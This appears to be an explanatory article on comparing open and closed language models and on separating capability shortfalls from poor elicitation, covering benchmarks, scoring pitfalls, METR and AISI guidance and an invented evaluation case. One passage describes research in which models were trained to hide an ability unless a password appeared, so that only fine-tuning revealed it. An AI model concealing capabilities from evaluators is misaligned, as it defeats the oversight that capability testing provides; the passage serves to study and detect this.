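Whole-reply tasks were harder for nearly every model, even though they have far fewer constraints. *LIFT* attributes this to scope, since the drop remained for all but one model when the researchers compared only tasks with at most ten constraints. But an outline spreads ten constraints over several sections, while a whole-reply task applies all of them to the same text. The layout also differs, because prompts with an outline list the constraints as bullets under each section and whole-reply prompts put them in running prose. Such a change greatly lowered the score of one of the five models in Eliav's experiment, so layout may account for part of the change in ranking. An overly strict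 judge is an unlikely cause, because the same judge accepted 292 of 305 items when given a whole document instead of one section.

### With and without a written procedure

The gap is much larger in work that requires many steps. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 closed and eight open models as agents that wrote code and ran software on their own, using 56 tasks with brain scans. Each task came in two versions, with and without a protocol that named the tools, processing steps and settings. Both versions gave the goal, the data and the required outputs. A program compared the results with reference outputs, so no model judge affected the scores.

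| Condition | Closed models | Open models | Gap between the best of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| With protocol | 0.935–0.994 | 0.497–0.845 | 0.149 |
| Without protocol | 0.810–0.949 | 0.125–0.658 | 0.291 |

Without the protocol, scores fell by 0.09 on average for closed models and by 0.38 for open ones. A model that ignored the protocol would score about the same with or without it. Every open model scored higher with it, by between 0.09 and 0.51, so they must have been using it. The larger fall for open models is therefore not evidence that they follow instructions badly.

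In the second condition, the open models mostly lacked procedural knowledge, such as which program to run first and with what settings. The results by task type fit this explanation. For the three best open models, removing the protocol lowered scores by 0.14 on tasks that need a single tool and by 0.61 on pipelines with several steps. Supplying general know-how helped a little. On 28 tasks without protocols, the open model GLM-4.7-flash scored 0.363 with notes distilled from its own earlier attempts and 0.452 with notes distilled from a stronger closed model's attempts. The agents could read a library of written skills in both conditions, so some failures may have happened because they didn't look up an available procedure.

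The condition with a protocol tests instruction-following better, and there too the worst closed model beat the best open one. But the comparison is unequal in several ways. Zhong and colleagues ran the open models on local servers, and those with a size in their name range from 27 to 122 billion parameters, while the closed group included the flagships Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A run that exceeded its time limit scored zero, which could penalise a slow local server. The framework that gave the models their tools builds on the Claude Agent SDK from Anthropic, which also developed the top-ranked model. Each model also ran only once per condition.

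Some open models are much larger. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, although each uses only a fraction of them for any one token. Two further studies show how close such models come to closed ones, though both measure capability more than how well a model follows a prompt. In *BioStudyBench* (2026), agents had to reproduce findings from recent biomedical studies. With data and tools, four open models passed 70% of the tasks on average and four closed models passed 89%. GLM-5.3 passed 81%, more than the closed GPT-6 Luna (75%) but less than the other three closed models (93% to 95%).

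*K2-Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known issues in a test, while GLM-5.3, the best open model, found 51.5%. Most of this 26-point gap is due to GPT-6 Astra's exceptional score, since three other closed models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) found between 51.9% and 54.1%, within 3 points of GLM-5.3.

### Reasoning on one side only

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that users add during a conversation. In one part of the benchmark, each conversation has four to ten user turns and one to three formatting constraints, and a program checks whether the final reply meets all the constraints. In the other part, the requirements are mostly about content or manner, such as keeping a persona, and three model judges check most of them.

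The five closed models reasoned before answering. Eight of the nine open models ran with reasoning switched off, and the ninth, gpt-oss-120b, ran at medium effort because its reasoning can't be switched off. On the formatting tasks, the closed models met every constraint in 34% of replies on average, and the open models in 20%. The best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.4%, and the best open model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 28.8%.

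In a separate experiment, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. These gains of 15 and 12 points are about as large as the average gap between the two groups. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B would move from ninth place to second in the main ranking, roughly level with Gemini 3.5 Flash (36.2%) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (31.5%), but still 11 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment covered only three open models, so the size of the effect on the others is unknown.

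Xu and colleagues left reasoning off because it worked badly at temperature zero, the setting they used to make the open models' replies reproducible. With reasoning on at that temperature, Qwen3.5 9B fell into repetition loops that used up all of its 32,768 tokens on 73% of the formatting tasks, compared with 2% under the sampling settings its developer recommends. An evaluator who ran every model with reasoning on at temperature zero, for fairness, would have recorded Qwen3.5 9B as unable to answer most of the formatting tasks.

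Closed models produced 246 of the 249 empty replies on the formatting tasks, partly because some providers filter certain prompts. Each empty reply counted as a failure, and the 246 made up about 4% of the closed models' replies.

On the tasks about content and manner, every closed model outscored every open one under every judge. Averaging the published scores by group gives a gap between closed and open models of 13 points with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 as the judge, and 10 points with the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored strong models lower and weak models higher than the other judges did.

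The task selection may also have favoured one closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the tasks in this part. The researchers kept only the tasks that it solved in at most eight attempts, and it then came first with 76.5%. It also came first when GPT-5.5 or gpt-oss-120b was the judge, so a preference for its own answers doesn't explain the result. But changing the judge doesn't correct for using only tasks that Claude could already solve.

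Open models' success rates didn't fall more than those of closed models as formatting constraints were added. With three constraints instead of one, Qwen3.6 27B kept 35% of its success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 27%. Only the two Gemini models kept about half.

### Two ways of scoring the same runs

CTI-REALM is a security benchmark in which an agent reads a report about a cyberattack, searches stored logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 19 open and seven closed models on 50 of these tasks with the same software. They scored the stored runs first with the benchmark's own stage scores, which mostly record what an agent did or mentioned along the way, and then with new scores based on what it finally submitted. The table compares the median open model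 with the median closed one.

| Stage | Open, original | Closed, original | Open, new | Closed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Querying the logs | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Writing the detection query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Writing the portable rule | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Rescoring the same outputs turned the open models' lead on the first two stages into a lead for the closed models. To score how well models named techniques, the original code searched everything the agent produced, including its reasoning, for the right catalogue numbers, although the task never asked for those numbers. The GPT-5.6 models return their reasoning encrypted, so the code couldn't find any catalogue numbers in it. This probably explains part of their low original scores, which rose by 23 to 36 points when the researchers instead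 checked the techniques named in the submitted rule.

The original querying score required at least two different queries that returned results. GPT-5.6 Terra met this requirement on 52% of the tasks, although on every task it tested its query before submitting it. The original score therefore penalised it for making few queries.

The medians also depend on which models are in each group, since the 19 open models include several small ones. The best open and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on every new score, and Garg and colleagues warn against ranking them on such small differences. GLM-5.3-flash's overall score varied by the same amount between runs, from 0.74 in the reported run to 0.70 in another.

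The message limit and reasoning setting also affected overall scores. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task and gives zero for every stage if an agent hasn't finished by then. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with a higher limit. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.39 with reasoning off, its default, and 0.52 with reasoning on. At the higher limit, two open models, GLM-5.3-flash and Kimi K3, had the two best overall scores on the original measure.

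### A small open model against GPT-5

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. On the simplest tasks, which involve following instructions without tools, Gemma 4 26B passed all 45 runs and GPT-5 passed 36.

All nine of GPT-5's failures came from one task, a summary of an incident, and it passed every run of the other four tasks at this level. In the failed summaries, GPT-5 had rephrased the source in technical terms that the keyword matcher didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the scoring isn't to blame, because Gemma passed the same check. Gemma's pass shows that the check can be passed, but a matcher can accept one correct summary and reject another that uses different words. The result is good evidence that a small open model can follow simple instructions, but weak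 evidence that it does so better than GPT-5.

GPT-5 and Gemma each passed 60% of the 30 tasks. On the hardest tasks, which require a model to follow a set of constraints over many tool calls, GPT-5 passed 10% and Gemma passed none. On these tasks, GPT-5 often gave up early or planned without acting, while Gemma often ran out of steps or called tools that don't exist.

In one experiment on structured prompts, researchers told four open models to plan, then execute, then submit, and all four scored lower, by 5 to 33 percentage points. Ministral 3 8B, which lost the most, followed the instruction to call no tools while planning, then wrote its answer without starting the execution phase. The experiment included no closed models, so it doesn't show whether they perform better with such a prompt.

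A different instruction helped the same model. On one task, it had worked out the answer in all five runs but never submitted it. Adding a sentence saying that it must call the submission tool raised its score from zero to five out of five. The sentence did not improve the scores of the other four models tested, including GPT-5.

### What each study keeps equal

Six differences other than access to the weights could produce a gap between open and closed models: model size, release date, whether the model reasons before answering, who hosts it, how the evaluator scores its replies, and whether the prompts or tools suit one developer's models. The table shows which of these each study kept equal for the two groups.

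| Study | Size | Release date | Reasoning | Host | Scorer | Prompts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LIFT* | partly | partly | not reported | not reported | yes | yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | no | no | not reported | no | yes | no |
| Xu and colleagues | no | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Garg and colleagues | partly | partly | partly | not reported | yes | yes |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | no | no | partly | no | yes | yes |

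No study can fully control for model size, because developers of closed models rarely publish it. The best substitute is to include both flagship and small models in each group, as *LIFT* and Garg and colleagues did. Closed models don't always have the advantage of being newer. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, about eight months before the Gemma 4 family that matched it.

All five studies used the same scorer for open and closed models, but the keyword matcher and the search for catalogue numbers each put some closed models at a disadvantage because of how those models write or what they reveal.

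Giving models the same prompt is fair only if it suits them about equally well. The tasks in *LIFT* come from an older Qwen model that was not among those tested, so they are less likely to favour one of the leading models. Identical settings can also be unfair. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their models at temperature zero, which caused repetition loops in Qwen3.5 9B. That setting may have lowered the scores of some open reasoning models.

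### Weaker models or unequal set-ups

One of two possible explanations for the results is that open models are less robust, so a long or unusual prompt harms their performance more. Brittlebench supports this, since padding the prompt hurt its open models much more than its closed ones. The study by Zhong and colleagues also supports it, because the two groups did not overlap even when the prompt spelled out the whole procedure. Xu and colleagues found no overlap on requirements about content and manner under any of three judges, so a biased judge is an unlikely cause.

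The other explanation is that evaluators often test open models under worse conditions. Most of those open models had their reasoning switched off, and on formatting tasks that setting alone lowered scores by about as much as the average gap. Local servers add risks that closed models mostly avoid, such as a wrong chat template or a short context window. None of the five studies tuned settings and prompts with equal effort for every model.

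Unequal conditions probably explain much of the gap on short formatting tasks, but they are a less convincing explanation for long technical work. On that work, GLM-5.3 and other large open models still trailed the strongest closed ones, partly because they lacked knowledge that a clearer prompt would have to supply.

Size and later training seem to matter more than whether the weights are public. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as closed flagships on constraints that applied to one section, and better on constraints that applied to the whole reply. When given many constraints, the closed models GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy much as the open Qwen3 32B did. Many comparisons test an open model that fits on a local server against a closed flagship, so the reported effect of openness is an effect of size.

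Whether to correct for the set-up depends on the decision the evaluation informs. A hospital that has to run a model on its own computers should count the losses caused by its hardware and software, because its staff will experience them. A regulator assessing what someone could do with the published weights should exclude them, since another user can switch the reasoning on and fix the template.

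## Telling a lack of capability from a failure of elicitation

An evaluator who wants to exclude the effect of the set-up from a score first has to measure it. In symbols, the elicitation gap between the current score S and the score S* after better elicitation is:

gap = S* − S

The definition of S* needs to state a limit on elicitation effort, because with enough training an evaluator could teach the model the subject instead of revealing what it already knows. Even with that limit, evaluators can observe only the best score found so far, not S* itself. If a new prompt raises a model's score from 30% to 55% on fresh items, the original score was at least about 25 points below S*.

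Success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure is. If a model reliably solves a set of problems in one set-up, and the set-up doesn't give away the answers, the model can solve them. If it fails, the evaluator knows only that it failed in that set-up. It might succeed with another wording, a longer reply limit or a corrected chat template. Ruling out such problems with the set-up strengthens the case that the model lacks the capability, but can't prove it.

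The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

### Guidance from METR and official bodies

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests whether AI models could act dangerously on their own, published elicitation guidelines that sort failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal, and a failure to follow simple formatting.
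- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a technical concept, lack knowledge of the field or forget the goal.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Evaluators first work on development tasks, where they fix the spurious failures and try to reduce the real ones. They then run separate test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs there, they can fix the fault and rerun the task, fix it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures that remain after an honest attempt to fix them still count as failures in the score.

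According to METR, signs of a spurious failure include that an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and that it tends to recur in the same direction. An answer in the wrong place fits this description well, but empty analysis under the right headings fits less well, since it can take some expertise to tell a vague paragraph from a useful one.

Rerunning only the failed tasks can inflate a model's score. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each task would score 50% on average in one run, but 75% if the evaluator reran only the failures. In its example protocol, METR notes that results can vary a lot between identical runs, even at temperature zero. After a fix, it is safer to rerun every task the fault could have affected, including those the model passed.

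METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not tried the whole method in a full evaluation when it published them. METR's *autonomy evals guide* adds that the method overestimates a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly class failures as spurious, and can underestimate them if evaluators miss failures that are easy to fix.

The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They find and fix egregious failures, and try the prompting techniques that could plausibly help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. These reports help outside readers too, because a low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability after twenty serious attempts than after one.

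More recent advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft guidance. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
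- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big tuning set. The network also asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

### Splitting the score into readability and accuracy

Before changing anything, an evaluator can find out how much room there is for a formatting problem. Let v be the share of replies that the scoring code can read, and a the accuracy among those replies. Unreadable replies earn nothing, so the strict score is

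S = v × a

If 60% of replies are readable (v = 0.60) and 80% of those are right (a = 0.80), the strict score is 0.48. Out of 100 replies, 48 are right, 12 are wrong and 40 are unreadable.

Now suppose that perfect formatting would leave the readable answers unchanged, and that the model would get a share u of the other items right. Its score would then be

S′ = va + (1 − v)u

Since u lies between 0 and 1, the score under perfect formatting lies between 0.48 and 0.88. Some studies report only a, which amounts to assuming that u equals a and gives a score of 0.80.

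The bounds are sometimes too wide to be useful. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, the code could parse only 10 of Phi-4-Reasoning's 238 replies to school maths problems under the simplest prompt, and all 10 were right. The bounds on its accuracy therefore run from 4% to 100%.

The assumption that u equals a fails when replies to harder items break the format more often. A model may reason longer on a hard item and hit the length limit, or finish without settling on an answer. The readable replies then come mostly from easy items, and a is too high. The invented numbers below have the same v and a as before.

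| Items | Number | Readable | Right | Expected right if all were readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 42 | 46.7 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 6 | 20.0 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 48 | 66.7 |

The last column applies the accuracy on easy items with readable replies to all easy items, and does the same for hard items. The result is 67%, well below the 80% given by *a*. Even 67% may be too high, because the unreadable replies in each group could come from its harder items.

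Real models often show this pattern. In data from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the extraction code failed on 0.1% of Apertus 70B's replies to the easier ARC science questions and on 21.2% of its replies to GPQA's graduate-level ones. For the 3B Llama 3 model, the failure rate rose from 5.2% to 32.4%. For EuroLLM 1.7B, it fell from 98.7% to 83.0%, so an evaluator has to check the pattern for each model.

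Accuracy among readable replies is sometimes a good guide to what a model can do. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash had to describe scenes in JSON. A fix to the way the software generated and routed the output raised the share of readable replies from 20.8% to 99.3%, and the share of all replies that met the accuracy standard from 9.0% to 45.1%. Dividing the second share by the first shows that accuracy among readable replies was 43% before the fix and 45% after it. Nearly all of the gain came from readability, so the original 9% was a very poor measure of what the model could describe.

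Dropping unreadable replies can also distort a comparison. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, trained small Qwen models to judge whether claims containing numbers were true, and scored only the readable verdicts. On one outside dataset, the trained and untrained models didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but the untrained model gave no readable verdict on 37.5% of the claims. Training had mainly raised the share of claims that received a readable verdict, which the accuracy scores alone don't show.

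The bias can also arise within one model. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed models' internal computations and asked the models to report on them. Unreadable replies generally became more common as the disturbance grew, so dropping them removed more cases from one side of the comparison. The study therefore gives results both without those cases and with them counted as reports containing no evidence.

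This matters little when v is close to 1. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found more than 5% unreadable replies in only nine of 240 runs. Replacing those replies with random answers instead of dropping them changed the results by less than half a point for all 15 models. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − v, so an evaluator who needs to know a score only to within 5 points can ignore the problem once 95% of replies are readable.

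### Checks on the existing replies and the software

The easiest test is to read failed replies. About 30, chosen at random, are enough to start with, since a cause behind one failure in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends starting with a general question and narrowing it to specific conditions while reading. Once the categories are clear, a language model can sort the remaining replies, if people check a sample of its labels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) shows how to build a scanner of this kind for refusals.

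Cut-off replies, refusals and answers in the wrong place suggest a problem with the set-up. Complete replies with a definite mistake in the reasoning suggest that the model lacks the ability, though an ambiguous question can also cause them. Reading some successes is useful too, because a model can pass by luck or through a scoring error.

The next things to check are the chat template and the length limit, which are among the most common software causes of ignored prompts. If correcting them raises the score, the old score partly reflected the fault. If the score doesn't change, the evaluator has ruled out two explanations at little cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also suggests running the exploratory items and checking that the results roughly agree with the developer's published scores. The evaluator should explain any large difference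 before the main run.

The same length limit can cut off some models more often than others, and a model given more room may still answer wrongly. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, set a limit of 2,048 tokens for competition maths problems. It cut off 49 of 450 replies from three Qwen models before they gave an answer, but only 5 of 300 from two DeepSeek models. With 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five of those replies, and the scoring code marked three right and two wrong.

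Lenient re-scoring, which accepts the right answer anywhere in the text, also needs no new replies. If the score rises a lot, many of the failed replies contained the right answer, but either the model put it in the wrong form or the original scorer parsed it incorrectly. If the score barely rises, most of the failed replies don't contain the right answer, though the model might still produce it under other conditions.

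The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Yang and Hou's scoring code put the DeepSeek models 7.9 points behind the Qwen models. Three model judges then re-marked answers that the code had rejected, and counting an answer as right only when all three agreed put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead. Yang and Hou warn that the check did not cover both groups equally. But apart from replies that the limit had cut off, it missed only four of the Qwen failures, which could add at most 0.9 points to Qwen's score, so unequal coverage can't explain the reversal. The judges re-marked almost no answers that the code had accepted, however, so the check could raise scores but not lower them. An evaluator should re-score all the models in the same way and include a sample of accepted answers.

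### Tests that change the prompt or the output

If a large shortfall remains after the quick checks, the evaluator has to run the model again on the tuning items, changing one thing at a time. Asking for each part of a structured prompt separately shows whether the shortfall comes from the parts or from combining them. A model that can't name the risk when asked for nothing else probably has trouble with the subject. If the model handles each part alone, combining them has lowered performance only if the combined score is clearly below the product of the separate scores.

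*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a task when they don't have to supply the knowledge or the plan. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models only had to look up each number and add it. Most got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3 32B without reasoning, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of the trials. The researchers checked that format errors weren't the main cause. A model can therefore know how to do every step and still be unable to carry out a long series of them, which is a particular kind of capability limit.

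In the same experiment, models without reasoning made more mistakes in later turns when Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the earlier ones. An evaluator who tests the parts of a prompt separately should therefore put each one in a fresh conversation, so that one bad answer doesn't affect the next.

Worked examples show the model what a finished reply looks like. They should come from a different subject, because an example from the same subject might supply facts the model lacked. If the examples raise v and leave a unchanged, the model hadn't understood or adopted the format. If a rises too, the prompt had probably left it unclear what kind of answer counted. If the examples change neither, that is weak evidence, because some models read an answer correctly and still don't copy the format they are shown.

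Enforcing the format through constrained decoding pushes v towards 1 and lets the evaluator see the answers that were missing from the split. A score close to the upper bound means the model had most of those answers. A score close to the lower bound means either that it didn't have them or that the constraint interfered. To tell these two cases apart, the evaluator should include a free field for reasoning before the answer and check the answer field for placeholders.

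### More reasoning and fine-tuning

A larger reasoning budget costs more because every reply gets longer. It can also lower v, the share of replies with a readable answer, while raising the score. In the ARC-Challenge test of *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, letting the four models reason briefly before answering raised the share of replies without a readable answer from 3.3% to 7.4%, but it also raised accuracy among the readable ones from about 60% to 96%. An evaluator who checked only whether answers were readable would have judged the prompt with reasoning worse.

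On the running-total task, reasoning helped far more when models had to process many words in one turn. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Evaluators who tested DeepSeek-V3 only without reasoning would have learned little about what the same underlying model could do with more training and room to reason.

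This test requires trying more than one larger thinking budget. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the evaluator hasn't found its limit. If the score levels off over several budgets, the remaining errors probably aren't caused by a lack of thinking time.

Fine-tuning on the format comes last because it needs training data, computing power and access to the weights or a training service. The training examples should have the required layout but simple or unrelated content. If the score on the real subject then rises, the model probably already had the ability, because the training contained nothing about the subject.

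Improvement after training on the task itself doesn't show that a model already had the ability. Aarnes and Setty included claims in which symbols replaced the number, and the answer key counted all of these as false. Qwen3 8B got 9% of them right before training, 100% after training on all the types of altered claim, and 13% after training that left out this type. The full training had evidently taught the model how to treat a claim with a missing number, so the rise from 9% to 100% doesn't measure hidden ability.

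The best evidence that prompting can miss an ability comes from Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough. On a programming task, models trained with a new, more resistant method revealed the ability only after fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

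The researchers had trained their models to hide the ability. The result shows that a model can have an ability even when many prompts fail to elicit it. It doesn't show how often prompting fails in everyday evaluations, because an ordinary model that leaves out a heading may be much easier to correct. METR suggests also using a model with a locked ability to check the evaluator. A working evaluation procedure should give the model the same score whether or not the ability is locked.

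If the model still fails after all of these tests, a lack of capability is the most plausible explanation. The evaluator can then report what they tried, how much effort it took, and which mistakes remained.

### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. A company wants to use an open model to assess security incidents. The prompt asks for an analysis under the headings Risk, Evidence and Recommendation, then a severity level from 1 to 4 on the last line. The evaluator has 405 incidents with known severity levels and uses 5 for exploration, 300 for tuning and 100 for the final evaluation. The evaluator scores only the severity level.

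| Test on the 300 tuning items | Readable | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 150 | 105 |
| Chat template and length limit corrected | 240 | 162 |
| Lenient reading of the same replies | 280 | 186 |
| Severity asked for on its own | 297 | 195 |
| Two worked examples added | 291 | 192 |
| Format enforced as well | 300 | 189 |
| Examples and a larger reasoning budget | 294 | 219 |
| The same after fine-tuning on the format | 300 | 222 |

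In the original set-up, v is 0.50 and a is 0.70, so the strict score is 35% and the bounds are 35% and 85%. The evaluator reads 30 of the unreadable replies. Many stop in the middle of a sentence, and some continue the user's message instead of answering it. The marker that opens the model's reply is missing, and the length limit is too low for three sections. Correcting both raises the score to 54%.

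Reading the new replies leniently adds 24 right answers, most of them in the Risk section instead of on the last line, and brings the score to 62%. Asking only for the severity level gives 65%, so the three headings lower the score only slightly once the software works. With two worked examples, about a delayed delivery and a broken lift, nearly all the replies are readable and the score is 64%. Enforcing the format then changes the result by three answers out of 300, which could easily be chance, so formatting no longer explains the errors.

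The larger reasoning budget adds 27 right answers, and still larger budgets add none. Fine-tuning on reports from unrelated subjects adds 3, which is again within the noise. The evaluator then reads the 81 items that the model still gets wrong with both the examples and the larger budget. About half involve industrial control equipment. When the evaluator asks in a separate prompt what this equipment does, the model describes it wrongly. When the prompt includes a short description of the equipment, the model gets most of the severity levels right. The model therefore lacks knowledge of the equipment, which changing the prompt's layout would not supply.

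Finally, the evaluator runs two set-ups on the 100 unseen incidents. The original gets 36 right, and the one with examples and more reasoning gets 70, so the estimated elicitation gap for this amount of effort is 34 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 47 points, so the original set-up clearly caused a large part of the low score.

### Choosing a prompt on separate items

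The evaluator in the invented case kept 100 incidents aside because choosing the best of several prompts inflates its score. Suppose someone tries ten prompts on the same 100 items, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every one of them. Each measured score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The winning prompt would therefore seem to score about 58%, and all 8 extra points would be noise.

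The inflation is usually smaller than that, because an item that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the others. If the prompts' scores have a correlation of ρ, the 8 points are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve them. Using more items also reduces the inflation, which would be at most about 2.4 points with 1,000 items.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another protects the estimate from bias caused by the evaluator's own choice of prompt. This differs slightly from the usual reason in machine learning. Trying out prompts doesn't change the model, so there is no danger that it learns the test items.

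Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect with eleven open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the items used to select it, the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. But that reference is close to an average over all the shortlisted prompts, so the gap also includes any real advantage of the winning prompt. Repeatedly selecting a prompt on half of the items and scoring it on the other half gave a result 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score, and this smaller gap is a better estimate of the noise.

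The problem becomes serious with small samples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the version that scores best on a set of 8 to 256 items. Across nine settings, the winning score was inflated by about as much as sampling noise would predict. Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that among models of equal ability, those near the top tend to have scores that are too high and those near the bottom scores that are too low.

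### One shared prompt or one for each model

Two evaluators can follow all these steps and still rank models differently if one gives every model the same prompt and the other tunes a prompt for each. Suppose models A and B score 60% and 55% with a shared prompt, and 62% and 70% with their own tuned prompts. Both rankings can be right, but for different users. A is better for someone who has to use the shared prompt unchanged, for instance because several models have to serve the same software. B is better for a team that will choose one model and tune the prompt for it.

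The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between generating replies and scoring them. Scoring rules should always be the same for every model. How far to standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a model's results on a prompt that suits it badly are weak evidence of what it could do with a good one.

Comparing models with tuned prompts is fair only if equal effort goes into tuning the prompts for each model. The evaluator can fix the number of prompts, the tuning items and the computing budget in advance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tuned prompts for all eleven models with the same four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Even with equal budgets, a starting prompt written for one model favors that model, and people who know one model family well will waste fewer attempts on it. An automatic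 tuner with several different starting prompts reduces both problems.

Publishing the shared-prompt and tuned-prompt scores together takes little extra effort once both exist. The difference between them is a lower-bound estimate of the elicitation gap for the shared prompt, and a model with a large difference requires more work from its users.

### When poor instruction following is a lack of capability

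METR treats simple formatting errors as spurious because it wants to know what a model could do after moderate improvement. A buyer may need to count those errors as real failures if the people who will use the model can't apply the fix that made it succeed.

A company that builds its own software can correct a chat template, add two examples and enforce a format. It should count against the model only the cost of making these changes and any errors that remain after them, including errors that don't come from a lack of knowledge.

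For a general assistant, a failure under ordinary wording is part of the result, because members of the public write their own prompts and won't run an eight-step diagnosis when a reply ignores half of the request. A score from a carefully tuned prompt would be misleading. Failures also count when the model loses its place in a long task despite having the plan and all the facts. METR likewise classes forgetting the goal as a real failure.

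In a test of dangerous abilities, the elicitation methods that matter are those a malicious user could apply. The AI Security Institute notes that such users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Someone without training in machine learning could add examples to a prompt but might not be able to fine-tune a model. Scores at several levels of elicitation effort are therefore more useful here than a single maximum score.

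When an evaluation tests instruction following, accepting answers in the wrong format would remove what the evaluator set out to measure. A missing chat template is still a fault in such a test, because the model does not receive the instructions in the form it was trained on.

The invented model therefore has two defensible scores. The company should use 36% if it bought the model inside a product whose template and limits it can't change, and 70% if its own engineers will build the system.
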